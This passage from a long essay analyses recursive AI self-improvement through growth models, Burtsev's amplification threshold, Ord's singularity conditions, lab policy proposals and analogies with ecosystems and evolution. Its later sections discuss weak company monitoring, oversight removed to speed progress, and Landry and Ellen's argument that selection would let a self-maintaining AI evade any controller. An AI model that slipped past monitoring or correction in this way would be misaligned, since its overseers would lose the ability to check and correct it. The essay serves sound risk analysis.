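| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With r = 1.5, the doublings come so quickly that A would become infinite after four years. No real system could do that, so the model must fail before then, though it might hold for long enough to matter a great deal.

The loop can accelerate progress by itself only if λ is larger than β. Cotra assumes that research grows as the square root of labour, which means λ = 0.5, so β would have to be below 0.5. Companies also buy more chips and hire more people every year, so progress can speed up for a while even if r is below 1.

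In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI at Forethought, asks what METR's findings imply about this. He divides the loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, that labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. He was most surprised by how much labour recent models provide, and now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. METR's findings also count against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster, but they don't rule out a milder limit, in which a shortage of chips caps progress at several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way."

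### Burtsev's threshold

Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences adds delays and losses to this picture in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, which appeared in September 2026. Suppose that a company makes a lucky discovery and gets slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Its better AI helps it find further improvements, but the company also reaches the harder problems sooner. Whether the lead grows or shrinks depends on

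R = χa/σ.

Here a is the recursive gain, or how strongly better AI could raise research productivity, and χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next model. The term σ is the rate at which research gets harder as AI improves. Capability is on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling counts as an equal step.

Suppose that a = 3 and σ = 2. If half the gain gets through,

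R = 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75,

and the lead dies out. If four-fifths gets through,

R = 0.8 × 3/2 = 1.2,

and the lead grows. A company could therefore cross the threshold with no increase in a, just by getting better at putting its AI's discoveries to use. In the simpler growth model, λ corresponds to χa and β to σ, so R = λ/β, and R passes 1 exactly when r does.

Like the multiplication factor of a reactor, R doesn't determine how fast things are moving. Without a delay, the lead grows at a rate of

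v(χa − σ)

per unit of lead, where v is the speed of progress. Buying twice as many chips might double v, which makes a growing lead grow faster and a shrinking lead shrink faster. It doesn't change which of the two happens. A rich company with R = 0.75 can therefore progress much faster than a poor one with R = 1.2. METR's finding that progress has doubled is compatible with either value. To find R, researchers would have to measure whether each gain in AI's research ability produces a larger gain in the next generation.

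Delay also limits how quickly a lead can grow. The lead can grow by at most a factor of R in the time an improvement takes to feed back into research, however fast the research is. With R = 1.2 and a delay of half a year, doubling the lead takes at least 1.9 years, so someone watching progress over a few months could easily miss the growth.

Amplification can also end on its own. Burtsev assumes that any one approach to AI has a limit, and that σ rises without bound as AI approaches it. In one of Burtsev's simulations, a = 3 and R starts at 0.75, as in the example above. But by the time four-fifths of the gain gets through, σ has risen from 2 to 2.3, so R is only about 1.03. R peaks at 1.06 and falls below 1 again when AI is about 30% of the way to the limit. A new kind of architecture or training method could raise the limit and start another round of amplification.

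In the simulation, even this brief, weak amplification brings AI to the marker for human-level ability after 13 years, compared with 24 years without any feedback. Feedback that never crosses the threshold also brings the marker forward, by nearly three years when a = 0.5. When a = 15, AI passes that marker after 4.5 years and the marker for superintelligence less than half a year later. Burtsev chose these values to show what the model can do, and nobody has measured the real ones.

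### Labs that cross the threshold together

Companies also learn from each other, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose two labs each have R = 0.7 when working alone, and each unit of improvement in one also produces 0.4 units in the other. One unit in the first lab then leads to 0.7 units there and 0.4 in the second, or 1.1 in total, so the total keeps growing. If the labs stopped sharing, improvements in both would die out.

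Burtsev simulated three arrangements of this kind. Labs that shared freely went from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, even though they put in the least effort. Competing blocs of countries put in 1.5 times as much effort and took about 4.5 years, while closed labs took 6.1. A regulator who checked each lab separately could find every one below the threshold and miss that the group as a whole was above it.

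METR had found a closely related threshold in July 2026. Its economic model, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. For instance, if 1% more research labour speeds up research by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. The exponents λ and β are also elasticities. In both METR's model and Burtsev's, acceleration sustains itself when the ratio of feedback to the growing difficulty of research is above 1. Burtsev's model also includes the delay before improvements feed back into research, which can explain why a loop above the threshold may look unremarkable at first. Two groups reaching the same condition independently is a reason to trust the mathematics, but the unknown numbers are still hard to measure.

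### Infinite progress in a finite time

In the 1980s the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if AI systems worked on making computers faster. Suppose that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

by which time the computers have doubled in speed infinitely often. This is the growth model with r = 2 and k = 1/4.

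*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord's August 2026 paper for Forethought, proves a necessary condition for such a singularity. Capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if the times taken by successive generations of AI have a finite sum and their capability gains have an infinite sum.

Solomonoff's example meets both conditions, but either is easy to break. If the generation times were the same as in his example but each improvement were half the size of the last, infinitely many generations would arrive within four years and still add only a finite amount of capability. If the generations instead took 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 years and so on, each would be quicker than the one before, but their times would add up to infinity. There would then be no singularity, however large each finite improvement was.

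In the second case, if capability doubled with every generation, there would still be 82 doublings in the first ten years, a more than 10^24-fold increase. Ord's theorem rules out infinity in cases like this, but the people living through it would hardly notice the difference. A minimum generation time also prevents a singularity but not an explosion. If Solomonoff's generations could never be shorter than a month, computers would eventually become about 4,000 times faster every year.

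### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, accepts that models now help build their successors but doesn't expect explosive progress. He calls the process "lossy self-improvement" because friction uses up much of the gain. AI can automate research on narrow targets that a program can score, but building a leading model means balancing many goals at once. Adding more agents brings diminishing returns. Companies also still have to decide who gets scarce computing power, which depends on budgets and internal politics as well as good ideas.

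The data support the claim about losses. Anthropic's engineers produce 45 times as much code as in 2024, while its models improve only about twice as fast. METR found that the maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in a standard benchmark. Favaro and Clark report that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and that staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. Such bottlenecks matter more as everything else speeds up. If AI does 80% of a project 45 times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project goes only

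1/(0.2 + 0.8/45) ≈ 4.6

times faster.

But a loop can lose a lot and still amplify, as in the example with R = 1.2, where a fifth of the gain disappears every time. Lambert would need to show that the losses are large enough to keep R below 1, and nobody has. METR also saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year. It isn't confident about this, though, and Anthropic removed its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

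A better test is whether the pace keeps rising. If friction limits AI's help to a one-off boost, progress should settle at the new speed, but if the loop amplifies, progress should speed up again. On nostalgebraist's reading, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores have risen in roughly straight lines since their speed-ups. That favours Lambert, but there is only about a year of data for Anthropic. Cotra's argument also weakens the test, because research gets harder as it advances, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new speed. The loop could therefore be getting stronger even if scores rise in a straight line. Data from a few more model generations would help settle this.

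### Making each generation wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law to slow the loop. One of its rules would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

In these models, the proposal lengthens the generation time. If improvements take half a year to feed back into research and R = 1.2, a 75-day wait would raise the minimum time for a lead to double from 1.9 years to about 2.7. It would also rule out Solomonoff's singularity, because it would limit AI systems to about five generations a year. The extra time would give people a chance to test a model before its faults spread to its successor.

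A wait doesn't bring R below 1, so an amplifying loop would keep amplifying, only more slowly. The wait could even raise R if researchers used the time to find better training methods. With the same 75-day wait, an increase in R from 1.2 to 1.3 would be enough to cancel the slowdown. According to Lorica, Anthropic has raised this objection to a related idea from Pachocki, who suggested that companies agree on limits for pretraining loss and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic said companies might spend the delay improving their methods, or rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

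Amodei's wait lets development continue after 90 days even if nobody understands the new model, while Pachocki's limits depend on understanding and could last for weeks or years. A fixed wait is easier to enforce because a court can count days more easily than it can judge whether researchers understand a neural network.

### Growth models have no term for goals

All these models track how capable AI becomes, but not what it is trying to do or whether people could correct it if it went wrong.

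Burtsev's formula counts some oversight as a loss, because human review can lower χ by slowing the path from a discovery to the next model and blocking some changes. Burtsev points out that χ can still be high with people in the loop if they can evaluate and adopt the AI's work efficiently. But a company could raise χ from 0.5 to 0.8 either by building better tests or by letting its AI's code through unchecked, and R would be 1.2 in both cases. Favaro and Clark warn that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors.

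In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusions about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, progress counts as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

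In its October 2026 review, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, which the loop is designed to increase, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. It described Anthropic's risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

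## How far analogies with machines, organisms and ecosystems reach

Nobody has yet watched an AI system improve itself for many generations without human involvement. People therefore predict the outcome by analogy with other systems, and they disagree about which ones count as evidence. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about which systems count in November 2008, less than two weeks before Yudkowsky published his "flatline or blow up" essay.

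### Who chooses the categories

Yudkowsky distrusted predictions about AI that rested on its resemblance to past events. Hanson replied in the post *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that every comparison ignores some details, and that which details matter depends on the question. To work out how hard a hammer hits, you need its length and the mass of its head. To decide whether it would look good on a wall, you need its colour and texture, and can usefully compare it with a mask. Hanson analysed AI using the concepts that economists use to study innovation and growth, and so considered its closest precedents to be the arrival of humans, farming and industry, each of which suddenly sped up growth.

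These precedents are compatible with much faster growth. In other work, Hanson had estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Another speed-up of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson doubted that such a speed-up would take the form of a single, suddenly superpowerful AI.

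Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he would compare self-improving AI only with the origin of life, and only to judge how large an event it would be. His post the next day, *Whence Your Abstractions?*, objected that using one word for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He wrote that one could predict hemlock will kill Socrates either because it has killed other people or because its poison stops nerves from controlling muscles. A chemist could work out the second reason even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. Hanson replied that his categories weren't arbitrary, because thousands of researchers had tested the concepts behind them over decades.

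Yudkowsky also had a causal reason to discount the historical record, the same one behind "flatline or blow up". Evolution and human brains stayed almost fixed while they improved other things, whereas an AI could rewrite itself. The rare changes to how evolution or thinking works, such as sex and writing, were important enough to start new eras.

This is a good reason to doubt that old growth curves will continue, and it applies to most of the systems in the earlier sections. Self-tuning controllers couldn't change their tuning rule, for example, and the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change its archive. But this reason doesn't show whether growth would speed up or slow down. One reader also pointed out that Yudkowsky's own term "optimization process", which covers both evolution and human thought, was as broad as any of Hanson's.

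In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Foom Debate, Again*, Yudkowsky later called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", because the possible analogies are endless and everyone has a different one. His hemlock example suggests the best way to settle such disputes, which is to find out why the known system behaves as it does and then check whether AI shares that cause. The reactor analogy partly fails this check, because a growing chain reaction always heats the reactor's core, while a software improvement needn't damage anything.

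### Has anything on Earth ever run away?

In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, the software engineer Steve Newman compares AI with every recursive process in Earth's history. He argues that none of them "has ever spiraled completely out of control", since the Earth still exists in its current form, but he accepts that AI could be the first.

But nobody could have observed the alternative. Suppose that on 90% of planets with life, some runaway process kills everything before intelligence evolves. People on the other 10% would see no such disaster in their history. They would also see none if the risk were zero, so they can't tell from their survival whether the risk is 90% or zero.

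Other planets are better evidence than Earth, because we would survive to observe a disaster there. Many planetary scientists think Venus lost its water to a runaway greenhouse effect, in which heat evaporates water and the vapour traps more heat. That process also reached a limit when the water ran out.

A process that transforms a planet without killing everything on it can leave observers too, and Earth has had at least one. Roughly 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen from photosynthetic bacteria began to build up in the air. As the bacteria copied themselves, there were more of them to make both new bacteria and oxygen, which was poisonous to many other microbes. A commenter on *The Control Problem*, a 2023 post about AI, mentions the belief that oxygen-using life wiped out most of the ecosystem before it. There is little direct evidence of such a die-off, and microbes that avoid oxygen still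 live in mud and in our guts. The new atmosphere eventually made animals possible.

By Newman's standard, this process stayed under control, but it helped give the Earth its current form. If AI changed the planet as thoroughly before levelling off, it might level off far too late for people.

Yudkowsky similarly argues that someone who had seen only a lifeless universe might have expected the first self-copying molecule to fill its tidal pool and stop.

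Newman's economic argument is better. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year making widgets, and pays $5 million for research that makes production 3% more efficient. The research saves $300,000 a year, so it takes more than 16 years to pay for itself. Profits fund research and research raises profits, but the gains are too small for the loop to take off. Newman expects AI research to face similar trouble as improvements get harder to find. He also lists signs that would change his mind, including AI doing higher-level work such as improving training algorithms. Claude sped up a small training program 52-fold, which suggests that AI has begun to do such work. Newman considers this necessary for a take-off but not sufficient.

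### Chollet's claim about exponential growth

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, made a stronger claim in a 2017 essay. He argued that self-improving systems are everywhere. For example, better robots build better robots, and larger empires can conquer more land. But he claimed that bottlenecks, diminishing returns and reactions from the rest of the world always slow these systems down, so in practice their progress is linear or levels off, and is never exponential.

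Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He pointed to the world economy, which has grown exponentially despite all these obstacles. At 3% a year, it doubles about every 23 years. One such case refutes the claim that this "never" happens, but growth that slow is not an explosion, so we can infer little from it about whether AI would have one.

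Yudkowsky also objected to the argument that a self-reinforcing loop must be safe because similar loops are familiar, which he calls "precedented, therefore harmless". Hydrogen bombs and supernovae both release energy by fusion, but the fact that people have learned to live with the bombs doesn't mean they could live with a nearby supernova. Self-reinforcing loops also differ enormously in speed and size, even though they belong to one category.

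Chollet's best example is science. He argued that physics advanced about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent progress has been linear, though he blamed bureaucracy. Newman quotes a summary of research that makes the record look worse, because the rate of discovery usually stays constant while the number of researchers grows exponentially.

This is evidence that research gets harder, but it is weaker evidence about AI. More efficient AI software supplies more AI researchers, whereas a discovery in physics doesn't produce more physicists, who take more than twenty years to raise and train. The history of science can therefore help estimate how fast problems get harder, but it doesn't show what happens when research produces more researchers.

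Chollet suggested that coordination could also slow self-improvement, because a brain with smarter parts will have more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky asked why this hadn't stopped humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. His question is a useful test for any general argument against superhuman AI, but the fact that humans surpassed chimpanzees doesn't show that coordination never becomes a serious problem.

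### May's random ecosystems

The worry about coordination has a mathematical version, which *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (2026) traces to computer simulations by Gardner and Ashby (the builder of the homeostat). They studied how a system's stability depends on how densely its parts are connected. In 1972 the theoretical ecologist Robert May worked out the general rule.

Imagine n species whose populations are in balance. If something disturbs one of them, and the others have no effect on it, the disturbance dies away at a rate of 1. Now let the species affect each other. A fraction C of the possible links exist, and each has a random strength that is as likely to be positive as negative, with a standard deviation of s. If x is the list of disturbances and B is the table of links, then

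dx/dt = Bx − x.

Certain patterns of disturbance, spread across many species, grow or shrink as a whole. Without links, they all have a growth rate of −1. Random links spread the rates out over a disc around −1 (they are complex numbers, because some patterns also oscillate). For large n, the radius of the disc is about

s√(nC).

If the radius is above 1, the disc extends past zero, so some pattern almost certainly grows and the balance is unstable. The square root appears because each species is affected by about nC others, whose random effects partly cancel.

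If s = 0.5 and C = 0.1, a system with 30 species has a radius of 0.5 × √3 ≈ 0.87 and is very probably stable. With 50 species, the radius is 0.5 × √5 ≈ 1.12 and the system is very probably unstable. The threshold is 40 species. The larger system is less likely to be stable even though its species are no less stable by themselves and its links are no stronger on average.

Many ecologists had believed that richer ecosystems were more stable, and observations often support this. *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) notes that rainforests tend to be steady, while sparser arctic communities often fluctuate wildly. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* examined 116 food webs and found no relationship between stability and the number of species, the density of links between species, or the variation in link strength.

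May's result is correct for random links, but the links in a food web aren't random. More rabbits mean more foxes, and more foxes mean fewer rabbits, so each predator and its prey form a negative feedback loop. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) calculates how the type of link affects stability. With s = 0.5 and C = 0.1, random systems become unstable at 41 species. If every link joins a predator to its prey, the number rises to 303. If the two species in every linked pair either help each other or harm each other, which creates positive feedback, it falls to 15.

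Natural structure doesn't always help. When Allesina and Tang arranged predators and prey in the more realistic pattern of a standard food web model, the largest system that was usually stable shrank from 314 species to 149, still about three times the size of the largest random system that was usually stable. The general rule is also still disputed. *Higher-order interactions in random Lotka-Volterra communities* (2024) concludes that later extensions changed the numbers but kept a limit on complexity, while *Complexity-stability relationships* shows that more species and stronger links can increase stability in some random systems.

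Crossing the threshold needn't destroy a system, either. May's rule describes small disturbances around one balance point, and *Complex systems in Ecology* (2022) points out that species may persist after an ecosystem loses that balance, though their numbers keep changing. Neural networks at the edge of stability also keep working past a threshold where a simpler theory predicts failure.

### What an engineer can do that chance can't

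An engineer can choose the links in a system so that each part affects only the next one down a line. There is then no feedback, and every growth rate stays at −1 regardless of the number of parts or the strength of the links. Such a system can still magnify errors. If each part passes on twice the disturbance it receives, a steady push of one unit on the first part shifts the eleventh by 1,024 units, but the whole line returns to rest when the push ends.

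Engineers can also divide a system into blocks. May used Gardner and Ashby's results to compare random systems of 12 species. With 15% of the possible links, hardly any were stable. When he put the species into three separate groups of four, with 45% of the possible links within each group, about 35% were stable, although the number of links per species was roughly the same. Each group had about a 70% chance of being stable, so the chance that all three were stable was about 0.7³. An engineer could do much better by testing each block separately and replacing only the ones that failed, as Ashby recommended for large adaptive systems.

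May's result isn't the theorem about all complex systems that many people arguing about AI would like. We can't use it to work out how many modules a self-improving program can have, because nobody knows what n, C and s would be for software, and a bug isn't a small disturbance that fades by itself. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) reports that May wanted ecologists to find the "devious strategies of nature" that keep real systems stable. Similarly, growth in size and complexity doesn't by itself make an AI system fail, but something has to keep the connections in order, and a program that rewrites itself could undo a good arrangement as easily as improve one.

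### Would evolution defeat the controls?

Comparisons with evolution can support opposite conclusions. *The Selfish Machine* describes an argument by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun that AI won't develop a human-like drive for dominance, because natural selection didn't produce AI. The systems theorist Forrest Landry and the writer Remmelt Ellen argue that natural selection will act on AI anyway, and that no control system can stop it.

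Ellen's *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* gives the fullest account. It considers a fully autonomous AI, one that can maintain itself, including its factories and power supply, without people. Such an AI must keep making new parts as old ones wear out, and its code keeps changing as it learns. Some variants of code and hardware will have effects that help them last or spread, and those variants will become more common even if neither people nor the AI intended it.

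To prevent this, a controller would have to detect what is happening, model it, simulate the consequences, compare them with its goals and correct any problems. Ellen argues that it can do this for only a tiny share of the system's effects on the world, while selection acts on all of them. Worse, by removing the harmful variants it can detect, the controller leaves those it can't detect with less competition.

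In its last step, *The convergent dynamic we missed* contrasts what machines and people need. It gives the example of silicon, which factories melt at more than 1,400°C, while finished chips run best when very cold. People need something close to room temperature all their lives. Ellen concludes that selection would gradually push the environment towards what machines need, and that this would kill everyone within a few hundred years.

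The timescale is the weakest part of Ellen's argument. Ellen supports it by extrapolating a 1,000-year trend in energy use, which in less than 400 years would produce enough waste heat to make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead. This assumes that exponential growth continues for centuries without limit, and Ellen admits he can't calculate the rate of evolution. One commenter thought the selection would be so weak, and an advanced AI so good at correcting errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the Sun dies.

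Copying errors in software are easy to correct, so the error threshold that limits RNA hardly matters there. Suppose a system keeps three copies of a file and restores any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted between checks, and faults are independent, the chance that two are corrupted before the same check is about three in a trillion. Another commenter went further and proposed a large population of AI copies that constantly check one another's software and shut down any copy that has changed.

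Ellen replies that this works only when there is a correct version to compare with. A flipped bit is plainly an error, but a learning system is supposed to change, and nobody has a reference copy of what it should learn next. A hidden flaw in a neural network may also appear only in rare circumstances. A commenter suggested keeping the controller and its goals fixed while everything it controls adapts, but a fixed controller might fail to recognise new kinds of harm, and one that learns could itself drift.

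Still, the argument doesn't show that control must fail. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without tracking individual air molecules, so a controller doesn't need to follow most of a system's effects to keep the important ones within bounds. Nor does it need to catch every copy of a harmful variant. If a variant's numbers grow by 3% each generation and the controller then removes 5% of its copies, its numbers shrink by about 2% each generation. If the controller never caught the variant, its numbers would double about every 23 generations.

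Selection also needs inheritance. A scratch that happened to make one chip last longer would disappear with that chip, because factories build new chips from a design, not from the surviving ones. A software system, however, can copy whatever it has learned.

Landry and Ellen therefore need to show that some variants will always be harmful, self-spreading and invisible to every possible controller. Ellen's posts give reasons to fear such variants but do not prove that they must exist. The commenter who brought up oxygen thought the argument showed at most a practical difficulty, not a logical impossibility. Ellen replied that practical difficulty would be reason enough to restrict AI development.
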